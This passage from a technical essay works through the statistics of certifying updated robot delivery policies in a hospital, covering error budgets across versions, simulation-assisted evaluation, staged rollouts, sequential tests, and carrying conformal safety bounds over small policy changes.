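The error budget gives version j a share of δ/(j(j+1)), so version 50 gets 0.05/2,550, or about 0.002%. At that share, a test with no overruns needs about 1,080 trips instead of 299.

The increase is slow because the number of trips depends on the logarithm of the share:

n_j ≈ (ln(1/δ) + ln(j(j+1))) / α.

At α = 1%, doubling the version number adds about 140 trips, whether from 25 to 50 or from 250 to 500. Version 500 would need about 1,535 clean trips. The first fifty versions together need about 45,000, roughly three times as many as if each had a separate 5% risk.

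This affects good versions more than the trip count suggests. A version with a 0.1% overrun rate has only a 34% chance of completing 1,080 test trips with no overruns. If the operator allows three overruns, version 50 needs 1,780 trips, and a version with a 0.1% overrun rate passes about 89% of the time. Passing on the shares of approved versions to later ones avoids most of this problem.

### One failure in a million

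Suppose the hospital also wants to limit collisions that cause serious injury to one in a million trips. By the same formulas, a finite conformal bound needs 999,999 trips, and a certificate at δ = 5% needs about three million trips with no such collision, which would take the fleet more than 16 years. The Hoeffding correction would need about 1.5 trillion trips.

Even a test of three million trips would often reject safe versions. A version that causes a serious injury on one trip in ten million would have only a 74% chance of passing.

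The operator would have to repeat this test for every new version. If each version instead runs 1,000 trips without a serious injury, the 95% upper confidence bound on its serious injury rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million, which is 3,000 times the allowed rate. The bound would be the same for a version that causes no serious injuries and one that causes 100 per million trips, if neither caused one during the test. Recalibrating each version is practical at α = 1% but not at one in a million, unless the fleet is enormous or versions change very rarely.

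### Replacing some real trips with simulated ones

Robot developers usually run far fewer real trials than any of these tests require. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), evaluations of robots that handle objects often have only 10 to 60 trials. If no trial fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 4.9% after 60 trials and 26% after ten. Several research groups have therefore tried combining a few real trials with many simulated ones.

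Simulators are wrong in ways that are hard to predict, so the usual approach is to measure the error. The developer runs the policy on n real trials and reproduces each one in simulation. The average difference between the real and simulated scores shows how biased the simulator is. The developer then runs many more simulated trials, averages their scores and adds the correction. This helps when the simulated score rises and falls with the real one, because the difference then varies less than the real score does. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with k additional simulated trials and a correlation ρ between real and simulated scores, the variance of the estimate can fall by a share

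ρ² × k/(k+n).

With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.5 removes 25%. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so removing 81% of it has the same effect as running about five times as many real trials.

Luo and colleagues got their best result with self-driving cars. They had 138 real drives through intersections, a simulator that rebuilt the recorded scenes, and 781 additional simulated drives. The real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation above 0.99, and the combined data estimated the average distance as precisely as 807 real drives would have. A four-legged robot following speed commands was much harder to simulate. The correlation was 0.07, so simulation saved almost no real trials. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62 but used up 50 of the 200 real trials, and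 the variance fell by only about 6%. They equate this to 38% more real tests, but variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so a 6% reduction is equivalent to only about 6% more trials.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They used 60 real trials, each paired with simulation, and confidence intervals that are valid for small samples. For a policy trained on a single task, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. For a general-purpose policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was more than 20%. When they dropped the hardest starting position for the general-purpose policy, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the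 number of real trials needed. The developer doesn't know the correlation until the paired trials are done, so it's hard to plan on a reduction.

They also caution against intervals like those in *Sim2Val*, which rely on a variance estimate that can be too low in small samples. In a test where one simulator stood in for the real world, these intervals contained the true average less often as more simulated trials were added.

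Data from older versions can help in the same way. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained six versions of a driving policy on growing data sets. They used 1,000 evaluations of each of the first five versions to train a model that predicts how well a policy will do in a given scene, then adjusted the model with the sixth version's own 200 evaluations. This cut the variance of the sixth version's estimate by 38.4%, which makes its 200 evaluations worth about 325. The old results only improve the predictions, and the new version's own evaluations correct any bias. The "real" outcomes in this experiment came from a detailed simulation, so the saving on real roads could differ.

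All of these methods estimate an average score. An overrun rate is the average of scores that are 1 for an overrun and 0 otherwise, so in principle the methods could be used at the hospital's gate. But they can't bring the test below 299 real trips. Suppose a version goes over budget on 1% of real trips because people are startled by a fast robot, and the simulator never reproduces this. A test with fewer than 299 real trips would then show no overruns more than 5% of the time. When that happened, the simulated results would match every real trip, just as they would for a version that never goes over budget. Simulation can only save some of the trips above 299, which make a good version less likely to fail by chance.

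At one in a million, the minimum is three million real trips, unless the operator assumes something about the simulator, such as that it reproduces at least 90% of serious collisions. Testing that assumption at the same 5% level takes at least 29 real serious collisions, and 29 is enough only if the simulator reproduces all of them. A fleet with one serious collision per million trips would need about 29 million trips to have that many, although staged collisions with dummies might supply some.

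## How long does a release wait, and who bears the risk of the trial episodes?

The hospital's fleet completes 500 trips a day, so a 628-trip test might seem to take only a day or two. That is true only if every robot runs the candidate. In general, the wait for a release is

W = n / (f × m) + L + R.

Here n is the number of test episodes, m is the number of episodes the fleet completes each day, and f is the share of them that the candidate runs. L is the delay between the last episode and its outcome, and R is the time people need to review the results.

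If every robot runs the candidate, 628 trips take about 1.3 days. If the candidate gets 5% of the traffic, it runs 25 trips a day and needs about 25 days. At the same 5%, the fiftieth version's test of 1,780 trips would take 71 days.

For the robots, L is close to zero, because the operator can compute the closeness cost as soon as a trip ends. Other outcomes take longer to observe. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month test, at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital, of a model that predicts on admission how long a child on the heart wards will stay. The test covered 1,052 admissions, and researchers could check each prediction only once the child had gone home. Episodes overlap, so L adds to the wait only once.

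Dedicated test rigs are much quicker. In *RoboDojo* (2026), 180 physical trials of a robot policy took 202 minutes, including scene resets, and at that pace 628 trials would take less than twelve hours. One automated test cell in *AutoEval* (2025) ran about 850 episodes in a day, with about three minutes of human work instead of 16 hours. But a certificate from a rig covers only the episodes staged there. A certificate for the fleet has to come from ordinary deliveries, and the hospital orders only 500 a day.

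A short test also covers a narrower range of hospital conditions. If the whole fleet runs the candidate, the test might run only from Saturday to Sunday and include no weekday visiting hours. A 25-day test covers more than three weeks.

### The people who meet an uncertified version

The candidate has to run the fresh calibration episodes before it can be certified, so the people who share corridors with it during those episodes bear the risk. If it goes over budget on 10% of trips, a full test of 628 trips will include about 63 over-budget trips, compared with one or two for a version 1 that goes over on 0.2%. Giving the candidate less traffic spreads the over-budget trips over more days but doesn't reduce their total.

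The 628-trip test allows two overruns, so the operator can stop it at the third. Stopping then can't raise the chance of a wrongful release, because the candidate would have failed anyway. A version that goes over budget on 10% of trips reaches its third overrun at about trip 30 on average.

If the operator saw each overrun immediately, the test would cause at most about three of them at any traffic share. The share matters because operators react with a delay. While the operator doesn't yet know, the expected number of overruns is

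p × f × m × d,

where p is the candidate's overrun rate and d is the delay in days. Suppose the operator computes costs once a night. A candidate with a 10% overrun rate causes about 50 overruns on its first day if it runs the whole fleet, and two or three if it gets 5% of the trips.

The fleet's overall rate is a poor guide to this risk. If version 1 goes over budget on 0.2% of its trips and handles 95% of the traffic, the candidate could go over budget on 16% of its trips and the fleet would still meet the 1% limit. Nearly all of the extra risk falls on the people who meet the candidate. Assigning trips to it at random spreads that risk over all the wards and keeps the test representative. Sending it only down quiet corridors protects people in the busy ones but provides little evidence of how it would behave there.

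Operators can reduce exposure to risk from trial episodes by supervising the candidate policy, simulating it, running it silently beside the live policy, or releasing it in stages. Each method relies on an assumption in place of some of that exposure.

### Supervision and simulation

A supervisor walks behind the robot and stops it when something looks wrong. *ScaleEvals* (2026) describes more automated protection for robot arm tests, with remote intervention, automatic monitoring, zones the arm may not enter, and limits on speed and force. The assumption is that the protection doesn't change what the test measures.

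At the hospital, supervising the trial trips could easily undermine the certificate. When a supervisor stops a robot early, nobody learns whether the trip would have overrun. The operator can count every intervention as an overrun, which keeps the certificate valid, but then a nervous supervisor will cause good versions to fail. People may also give more room to a robot with an escort than to one on its own, and no counting rule can correct for that. Speed limits don't harm the certificate as long as they stay in place after release. Supervision also takes a lot of staff time. If a trip takes fifteen minutes, 628 trips take 157 hours, about four working weeks for one person.

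Simulated trips put nobody at risk, but they can't reduce the test for the hospital's certificate below 299 real trips. Badithela and colleagues list lighting, object textures and friction among the things robot simulators get wrong. For robots that move among people, how people react is harder to simulate than these physical details.

*DriveE2E* (2025) compares two ways that driving simulators handle this. Some replay recorded traffic, so the other cars move realistically but ignore what the tested car does. Others control the surrounding traffic with a model that reacts, but such models can be unstable or unrealistic. *SinD 2.0* (2026), built on drone recordings of intersections with traffic lights, allows both kinds of test. When nearby road users could react, the test became much harder for every driving policy, and even the most stable policy had a collision rate of 29.6%. The simulated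 road users may have caused some of those collisions, but an operator who had run only the replay would have had no warning of them.

### Running the candidate silently

In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the candidate policy receives the same live inputs as the policy in service and records what it would do, but nobody acts on its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines the method as testing in the intended clinical setting without affecting patient care. The Great Ormond Street test was a silent run, with the predictions hidden from the clinicians, and so was the first deployment of the chest X-ray system in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

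This suits predictions, because the outcomes arrive whether or not anyone sees the predictions, but it doesn't measure the effect on the people who would use them. The X-ray team point out that hiding the outputs removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, but also kept their test from measuring it. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of systems that detect Alzheimer's disease, proposes silent studies for checking calibration and the handling of failures, and later live trials for measuring changes in clinicians' decisions. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the researchers behind the scoping review report huge variation in how teams run silent trials and what they measure.

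Silent testing is a bigger problem for a policy that acts, because its actions affect what happens next. Suppose version 2 runs silently on a robot that version 1 is driving. A visitor steps out of a doorway and version 1 slows down, while version 2 outputs a command to keep going. The next camera image comes from the slower robot and shows the visitor walking past. Version 2 then chooses its next action in a situation that its own driving would not have produced, and the test doesn't show whether the visitor would have frozen or jumped aside if the robot had kept going.

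Small errors can also build up in a way that a silent run never shows. *VISTA 2.0* (2021), which describes a driving simulator built from recorded data, compares two ways of training a driving policy. Imitation learning, which copies human drivers, matched individual human steering commands more closely than the other method did. But when the policies drove the simulated car themselves, the other method kept closer to the centre of the lane, while imitation-trained policies commonly drifted off the road and couldn't recover.

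So a silent run yields no calibration trips for version 2, however long it lasts. It is an easy first check before the real test. It can reveal a candidate that crashes when a sensor reading is missing or issues its commands too late, and it shows how often the candidate would act differently from the version in service.

### Staged exposure and rollback

In a staged release, the candidate policy starts with a very small share of real traffic and gets more as the evidence improves. If it does badly, the operator rolls back, returning all traffic to the last certified version.

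In *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) propose an algorithm that chooses the size of each stage in a staged product release. The company sets a risk budget for the whole release. At each stage, the algorithm estimates from the results so far how harmful the release might be, then picks a group small enough that the remaining budget is unlikely to run out.

The hospital could do something similar with ordinary confidence limits. Suppose it is willing to accept ten over-budget trips during a trial and checks the costs every night.

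- In the first week, the candidate runs five trips a day. After 35 trips without an overrun, the 95% upper limit on its overrun rate is about 8%. At that rate, 125 trips would use up the whole budget in a single day, but 25 trips would use only two.
- In the second week, it therefore runs 25 trips a day. After 210 clean trips the upper limit is 1.4%, and 125 trips a day would cost at most about two overruns a day.
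- From then on it runs 125 trips a day, and it reaches 628 trips on day 18.

Increasing the traffic gradually is a week faster than holding it at a constant 5%, and a very bad version does most of its harm while it handles only five trips a day. A candidate with a 10% overrun rate typically reaches its third overrun on day six. All the trips count towards the 628 as long as the version and the pass rule don't change. The limits on the overrun rate determine only how fast the traffic grows.

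Rollback is effective against frequent, minor harm that shows up quickly, but it can't undo an injury. A candidate that seriously injures someone on one trip in a thousand has about a 47% chance of doing so at least once in 628 trips. Rollback also depends on the old version still being safe. During a staged release, version 1 keeps running most of the trips, so the operator has a current count of its overruns. But if the staff have got used to fast robots and changed how they walk, switching back to the slow ones does not restore the conditions under which version 1 was tested.

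### Stopping a test early

A good version could also pass the gate sooner if the operator could stop testing as soon as the evidence was strong enough. But repeatedly checking an ordinary test and releasing the version the first time it passes pushes the error rate above its limit.

*Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, reports calculations by Peter Armitage and colleagues from 1969 that show how repeated checks raise a test's false-positive rate. A 5% rate rises to 14.2% if the researcher checks the accumulating data at five equally spaced points, 37.4% with 100 checks, and 53% with 1,000. Repeated checks also raise the risk of a wrong release at the hospital. If the operator applies the five shortest tests in turn, from no overruns in 299 trips to four in 913, and releases the version at the first pass, a version with an overrun rate of exactly 1% gets through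 about 12% of the time. The version needs a lucky result at only one of the five points, and the operator stops there, before further trips can offset it.

One remedy is group-sequential testing, which BAC also uses. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that checking ten times without correction raises a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each check brings it back to 5%.

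Another remedy allows a check after every trip. The operator keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1 and changes like a gambler's money in a fair game. To test the 1% limit against a hoped-for rate of 0.1%, the operator multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, after each clean trip, and by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, after each overrun. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

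0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

so the score doesn't grow on average, and for worse versions it tends to shrink. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore release the version as soon as the score reaches 20, with δ = 5%, no matter how often anyone looks.

A version with no overruns reaches 20 after 332 trips. One overrun delays this to trip 587, and two delay it to trip 842. A version with a 0.1% overrun rate has a 72% chance of completing the first 332 trips without an overrun, and needs about 445 trips on average. At 25 trips a day, that takes 18 days, compared with 25 for the fixed test. Unlucky versions wait longer than they would in the fixed test, and no version passes in fewer than 299 trips.

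Robot researchers have used tests of this kind mainly to decide which of two policies is better. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) confirmed on artificial data that an ordinary test exceeds its 5% false-positive limit when the evaluator repeats it after each trial. They also applied sequential tests to recorded trials. Two towel-folding policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and the tests would have needed only 17 to 23 trials of each to tell them apart. The tests could not tell apart two policies that put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials.

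*Beyond Binary Success* gives totals for a larger set of comparisons, covering five household tasks with 50 robot trials per policy on each, or 500 trials in all. With pass-or-fail scores, the best sequential test needed 376 trials, 25% fewer. The whole reduction came from two easy tasks, and the other three ran to their limit without a decision. With partial credit for completed steps, the paper's own method needed 286 trials, 43% fewer than the full 500. Partial credit would help the hospital less, because its limit is on how often trips go over budget, not on how well they go on average.

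Choosing one of several candidates before the gate also takes trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks several policies with up to half as many robot trials as tests that split the error budget equally among all pairs. It starts by giving a larger share of the error budget to pairs that look easy to separate, and passes that share to the remaining pairs once the easy ones are settled. It also runs more trials on policies that are hard to tell apart. All of these tests assume independent trials, as the exact count does.

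### Candidates that are old before release

Suppose training produces a new candidate every night, and the gate takes 25 days to test each one. Over a year, the gate can test fewer than 15 of the 365 candidates. If it tests them in order of arrival, the queue grows by 24 with each test, and the tenth release goes out on day 251 with a policy that the engineers froze on day 10.

Running tests side by side doesn't solve this, because the gate can complete at most f × m / n tests a day. Five candidates that share the same 25 daily trips each take more than four months. Giving each candidate its own 5% of trips would shorten the wait, but then a quarter of all trips would run on uncertified versions.

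Network engineers face a similar problem when a sensor sends readings faster than the line can carry them, because the receiver ends up with old ones. They use the term "age of information" for the time since the newest delivered reading was taken. *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (2015) shows that keeping this age low is a different goal from sending as many readings as possible. According to *Minimizing the Age of Information through Queues* (2017), discarding old readings from the queue whenever a new one arrives greatly reduces the age.

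The hospital should therefore start each test with the newest candidate and drop the others. A release is then 25 days old when it enters service and 50 days old when the next one replaces it, if every candidate passes. Each failure adds another 25 days.

Abandoning a running test whenever a newer candidate appears would mean that no test ever finishes, because a new candidate arrives every night. *Age of Information* (2020), a survey, covers jobs that have less time left the longer they have been running, as a test with a fixed number of trips does. For these jobs, finishing the current one and then taking the newest keeps the average age within one job length of the best possible. One job length is negligible for a network packet, but it is 25 days for the hospital. The comparison is also imperfect because a newer policy can be worse than an older one, whereas a newer reading always replaces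 an older one.

The release's training data are old, but its certificate is based on trips from the last 25 days.

Submitting fewer candidates shortens the queue and saves error budget. Giving each candidate a larger share of traffic shortens its test but increases exposure per day. Most nightly candidates will differ only slightly from the version in service, but each test starts again from zero trips. Counting version 1's trips towards version 2's certificate would shorten the wait, but it requires an assumption about how much a small policy change can affect the costs.

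## Can a certificate be carried over a small policy change?

The earlier calculation about faster robots assumed that the extra speed adds one second to every trip's closeness cost, which pushed too many trips over the old 4.4-second bound. Now suppose the operator knows that the extra speed adds at most one second to any trip. A trip with a closeness cost of at most 4.4 seconds at the old speed would then have a closeness cost of at most 5.4 seconds at the new one. At least 90% of trips meet the old bound, so at least 90% meet the new one, which is still within the six-second budget. The operator therefore has a bound for version 2 before running it.

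Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for robots and vehicles that move among people. The operator measures the current version on fresh episodes, works out how much an update could change any one episode, and adds that amount to the safety margin. The procedure builds on adversarially robust conformal prediction, which keeps a bound valid when each new measurement may shift by up to a known amount, in this case because of the operator's update.

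### Adding the largest possible change

In the car and pedestrian simulation, each policy version π_j is the sequence of driving commands that minimizes the planning objective while keeping the car outside a tube of radius r around the pedestrian's predicted path.

- The current version runs n_j episodes. The score of each episode is the largest distance between the pedestrian's real and predicted positions.
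- The operator sorts the scores and reads off a bound q_j. With probability at least 1−δ_j over the sample, at most a share α of this version's future episodes will exceed q_j. This step uses the stricter conformal level from Hoeffding's inequality, so with 1,000 episodes, α = 10% and δ_j = 5%, q_j is the 62nd-largest score instead of the 100th.
- The operator needs a number β_T that limits how strongly the pedestrian reacts. If two versions' commands never differ by more than some amount d, the pedestrian's positions must never differ by more than β_T × d during an episode of T steps.
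- The next version's radius must satisfy

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + β_T‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖,

where ‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖ is the largest difference between the two versions' commands at any time step.

The next version is covered before it runs, as a comparison of how the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, would respond to each version shows. If the pedestrian stays within q_j of the prediction under the old version, switching to the new one can move them at most β_T‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖ further from the prediction, so they stay inside the new tube. This is true of every pedestrian, so the new tube contains the pedestrian at least as often as the old one did.

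The pedestrian's behavior changes after the update, and the old and new episodes are still not exchangeable. The procedure replaces exchangeability with a limit on how much the episodes can differ. Reweighting old episodes by likelihood ratios is another way to reuse them, but it only works if the old version sometimes took the actions the new one takes.

### The radius depends on itself

The operator can't calculate the right-hand side of the inequality directly, because it contains the new version's commands, and the planner needs the new radius to compute those commands.

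One solution is to search for the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality. The operator tries a radius, runs the planner to compute the commands for it, and checks the inequality. Each attempt requires solving the whole planning problem again.

The other solution is a formula. It assumes that changing the radius by one metre changes the commands by at most some amount L_U. Multiplying the two sensitivities gives κ = β_T × L_U, the largest change in the pedestrian's path, in metres, that a one-metre change in radius can cause. The condition becomes

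r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|.

If the measured bound q_j is at most the current radius, the radius can shrink. The absolute value is then r_j − r_{j+1}, and collecting the terms with r_{j+1} on one side gives

r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j) / (1 + κ).

If q_j is larger than the current radius, the radius has to grow, and the same steps give

r_{j+1} = (q_j − κr_j) / (1 − κ).

The growing case needs κ below 1. Otherwise, each extra metre of radius could change the pedestrian's path by a metre or more, and the radius would never become large enough to cover the change. Even below 1, a high κ means that a measured bound slightly above the current radius causes a large increase. With a radius of 1.0 metre and a measured bound of 1.1 metres, the next radius is 1.25 metres at κ = 0.6 and 2.0 metres at κ = 0.9.

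Shrinking is gentler, because the new radius is a weighted average of the old radius and the measured bound. In the quadcopter simulation, the radius started at 8 metres, κ was 0.6, and the first measured bound was about 1.31 metres. The next radius was therefore

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres.

Plain recalibration would have moved immediately to 1.31. If every later measurement had also been 1.31, the radius would have been about 1.36 metres after five updates. The actual radius was about 1.02 metres, so the measured bound must have fallen as the quadcopter's flying changed.

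### Results with the car and the quadcopter

In the car simulation, with 1,000 runs per round, α = 10% and δ_j = 5%, the transfer rule reduced the radius from its maximum to about 0.78, and the real path stayed inside the tube in at least 90% of runs throughout. Searching for the radius gave the same final value as the formula. Under plain recalibration, coverage fell to near zero in the early rounds. When the radius came from a single calibration, coverage stayed near zero.

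The single-calibration rule failed even though it added an allowance for each update. The allowance covers only the latest version change, but the measurement came from a version many steps back. As the radius settled, the allowance shrank towards zero, so the rule relied almost entirely on the outdated measurement.

A run counts as a failure when the pedestrian leaves the tube, and this pedestrian always moves away from the car, so low coverage doesn't mean that the car hit people. The simulation shows that the 90% guarantee was false under the other two rules, but it is weaker evidence that the transfer rule prevents harm.

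The quadcopter simulation used 200 runs per round to calibrate and another 100 to check the result. As the radius shrank, the quadcopter flew more directly and its average reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, higher than under any other rule. Coverage stayed above 90%.

Even the rules without a valid guarantee had no collisions, because the other quadcopters had learned to expect cautious neighbors and barely changed their behavior after an update. The margins were also wide, since the radii settled at 1 metre or more and a collision meant coming within about 0.12 metres. The result is therefore weak evidence for safety around hospital visitors, who haven't trained with the robots and may react sharply to a new driving style.

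The quadcopter study also has a gap in its statistics. It calculates a 90% bound for each neighbor separately and uses the largest of the five. Each neighbor then stays inside its tube at least 90% of the time, but the chance that all five do so at once could be as low as 50%. Scoring each run by its worst neighbor would fix this.

### What the operator needs to know about people

The guarantee is only as good as β_T, which describes how people react to a robot they haven't met yet.

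Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for β_T based on Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a system's next state can change per unit of change in its current state or the commands. Errors compound from step to step, so β_T can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. For the simulated pedestrian, if the car stays at least 0.8 away, each step can amplify a deviation by up to about 7.6%. Over a 50-step run, the formula gives a β_T of about 190. Changing the car's speed command by 0.01 would then add 1.9 to a radius that actually settled near 0.78.

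Because the formula is so cautious, the paper suggests estimating the two sensitivities from data. The engineers run the planner at a range of radii, record how much the commands and the pedestrian's path change, and use the steepest slopes they find. The probability that the estimate is wrong adds to δ.

A simulator can replay the same pedestrian with the same random choices against each version of the policy. A hospital can't do this with real visitors, so it can't separate a reaction to the new version from ordinary differences between people. It would also have to run the changed versions among visitors to see how they react, which is the exposure that transferring the certificate was meant to avoid.

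Some reactions have no useful β_T because they change abruptly, while the Lipschitz assumption requires a slightly different robot to cause only a slightly different response. A visitor deciding whether to cross in front of a robot either goes or waits, and a small increase in the robot's speed can switch one to the other. The fleet's closeness cost has the same problem. Following someone for ten seconds has a cost of zero at 0.51 metres and a cost of ten seconds at 0.49 metres. The hospital would do better to transfer a bound on distances, which change gradually, and derive the closeness cost from that.

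The method also assumes a safe starting radius. In a simulation, the operator can choose one large enough for any policy. The fleet could start from version 1, with a certificate from an ordinary release test.

The versions in these experiments differ only in their safety radius, so the planner or safety filter becomes less cautious but doesn't learn a new way of driving. A neural network that has trained on another month of deliveries can change in many ways at once. The formula with κ doesn't apply to it, but the general inequality does, with the difference measured as the largest change in commands in any situation. A network that behaves almost identically on average may act very differently in one rare situation, and that situation determines the size of the allowance.

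### Convergence and repeated rounds

The proof that the radius settles down requires κ to be below 1/3. Each round can multiply the distance from the final radius by up to

2κ / (1 − κ),

plus some sampling error. This factor is below 1 only if κ < 1/3. At the quadcopter's κ of 0.6, it is 3, so the theorem allows the distance to triple every round.

The radius settled anyway, possibly because the proof's factor of 3 applies only when the radius grows. When it shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1+κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1 and equals 0.75 at κ = 0.6. The quadcopter started from a very large radius, so its early updates shrank it. But an unlucky measurement could make the radius grow, and the proof doesn't rule out a series of such steps.

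Each round's safety guarantee holds without convergence, provided κ is correct and the planner can still find a path around the larger tube. If the radius keeps growing, there may be no such path, and the operator would then have no certified new version to release.

As with repeated release tests, the error probabilities add up over rounds. At δ_j = 5%, the union bound gives no guarantee over 20 rounds, and the chance that all 20 calibrations are sound could be as low as about 36%.

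The hospital could instead divide a 5% error budget equally across the 20 rounds, giving each round 0.25%. With Hoeffding's inequality and α = 10%, each round would then need about 300 runs to give any bound at all, so the car simulation's 1,000 runs per round would be enough but the quadcopter's 200 would not. With an exact binomial bound, each round would need 57 runs.

### Controllers that rely on a learned model

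*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to controllers that adjust their commands continuously. One type uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the system is safe and reaches zero at the edge of the safe region. The controller stays as close as it can to the desired command while preventing this number from falling too fast. The other type uses a control Lyapunov function, which measures the distance from a target state and must keep falling.

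Both types predict the effect of a command with a learned model, so they need a margin for the model's errors. Engineers can calibrate the margin by recording the largest model error in each run. But the margin changes the commands, so the system reaches different states, where the model may be less accurate.

Their small analytic example shows how badly this can fail. A vehicle starts between positions 0 and 1 and must not go below 0. In the learned model, the vehicle moves at the commanded velocity, but the real vehicle moves in the opposite direction. The calibration controller always commands a velocity of −0.3, which moves the real vehicle away from 0, so every calibration run is safe.

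The 90% calibrated bound on the model error in these runs is about 1.34. A barrier controller that uses this bound as its margin commands a velocity of at least 0.84 away from the edge. In every run, the real vehicle instead moves towards the edge and crosses it within 1.2 seconds, and the model error exceeds the bound.

Engineers would probably notice a model that gets the direction of motion wrong. The example proves that calibrating on a safe controller and then using the result to build another controller can fail completely, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

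The simulated tasks included steering through a maze of 17 round obstacles and balancing a pendulum, and the recalibrated controllers didn't fail in this way on either task. The margin was meant to cover the model error in 90% of runs.

| Result in the last round | No margin | Calibrated once | Recalibrated every round | Transfer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, margin covered the model error | not given | 66.8% | 87.2% | 99.8% |
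| Maze, runs without a collision | 26.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum, margin covered the model error | 0% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Pendulum, stable runs | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Having a margin mattered a great deal for safety, but how it was updated did not matter in these two tasks. A barrier controller is designed for the worst direction of error, so a run's error can exceed the margin and the run can still be safe. Earlier work chose the pendulum to suit a single calibration, so it is an easy case for the simpler rules. The pendulum's κ was 0.8, again well above 1/3 (the maze used 0.3), and its margin fell from 2.75 and settled at 2.38 within about two rounds.

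The 99.8% coverage in the maze is far above the 90% target, which means the controller was more cautious than necessary. Much of this caution probably comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which raises the calibration level to about 98.7% with 200 runs.

Unlike the car study, this version doesn't assume that the first controller is safe, so the first round can be dangerous outside a simulation, for example in a hospital corridor. In the maze, the initial margin came from runs with no margin, and a controller without a margin collided in 73.8% of runs.

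### Teams of robots

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* extends the transfer rule to teams in which robots of different types affect one another. Each type has its own margin, but changing one margin can alter the whole team's behavior.

Robots on the same mission aren't independent, so the method gives each mission one score per robot type. The operator decides how many robots of each type may exceed their margin. If none may, the mission's score for that type is the highest among its robots. If one of five may, it is the second-highest. A hundred missions with six robots each therefore count as 100 calibration points instead of 600. The hospital's trips need similar care, because several robots may share a crowded corridor.

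The method also replaces Hoeffding's inequality with the exact binomial count, which needs far fewer fresh episodes.

If no new set of margins satisfies the inequality for every robot type, the team returns to its original cautious margins. The method assumes that those margins are safe in every round, but a change in the surroundings could make that assumption false.

In one simulation, three light and three heavy drones carry a load together for ten seconds. The score is the largest gap between the force a drone commands and the force it actually applies. The sensitivities, 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones, are derived from known limits on the drones' behavior. When the same missions were replayed with different margins, no score changed by more than the sensitivities allow.

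After five rounds of 500 missions, the light drones' margin had fallen from 1.5 newtons to 0.159, while the heavy drones' margin had barely changed, at 1.481. The margins covered 99.93% of missions for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones, above the 90% target. The mean of the largest position errors was 0.077 metres, compared with 0.105 without margins, though the typical error rose slightly.

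This method suits drones because engineers wrote their controllers and know how strongly each one can respond. They don't know this about hospital visitors.

### What the fleet would save

Under the ordinary gate, a candidate that gets 5% of the traffic takes about 25 days to complete a 628-trip test. If the hospital had a trustworthy limit on how much an update could change the cost of any trip, the transfer rule would let version 2 go straight into service on all 500 daily trips. Its bound would be based on version 1's trips, so nobody would be exposed to an uncertified version.

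Version 2 would still need its own fresh episodes. Without them, the hospital would have to add another allowance for version 3, another for version 4, and so on. With a bound of 4.4 seconds, a budget of six seconds, and an allowance of 0.4 seconds per update, the fourth update would bring the bound up to the full budget.

The fleet can collect those episodes while version 2 makes its normal deliveries. After one day, it would have 500 trips, and the second-largest cost among them would be a valid new bound for version 2 at α = 1% and δ = 5%. The fleet could even update nightly if each update was small enough and the hospital accepted the extra caution.

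Each version still uses the same number of fresh episodes, but they are collected after release instead of before it. An error in β_T is therefore more dangerous than a bad candidate in a staged test. If people react more strongly than β_T allows, version 2 is already running every trip, whereas a staged test would run the bad candidate on only 5% of them.

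## What does a long-run guarantee promise a policy that never stops learning?

Even the transfer rule needs fresh trips from every version of the policy. One that updates after each trip can't supply them, so the operator has to rely on a running count of mistakes and make the system more cautious whenever the count gets too high.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, gave the standard rule of this kind, adaptive conformal inference (ACI). Suppose that before each trip, the fleet's software predicts an upper limit on the trip's closeness cost. The trip is a hit if its cost stays within that limit and a miss if it doesn't. Split conformal prediction would always use the same quantile of past costs as the limit. ACI widens the interval after each miss and narrows it after each hit:

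α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

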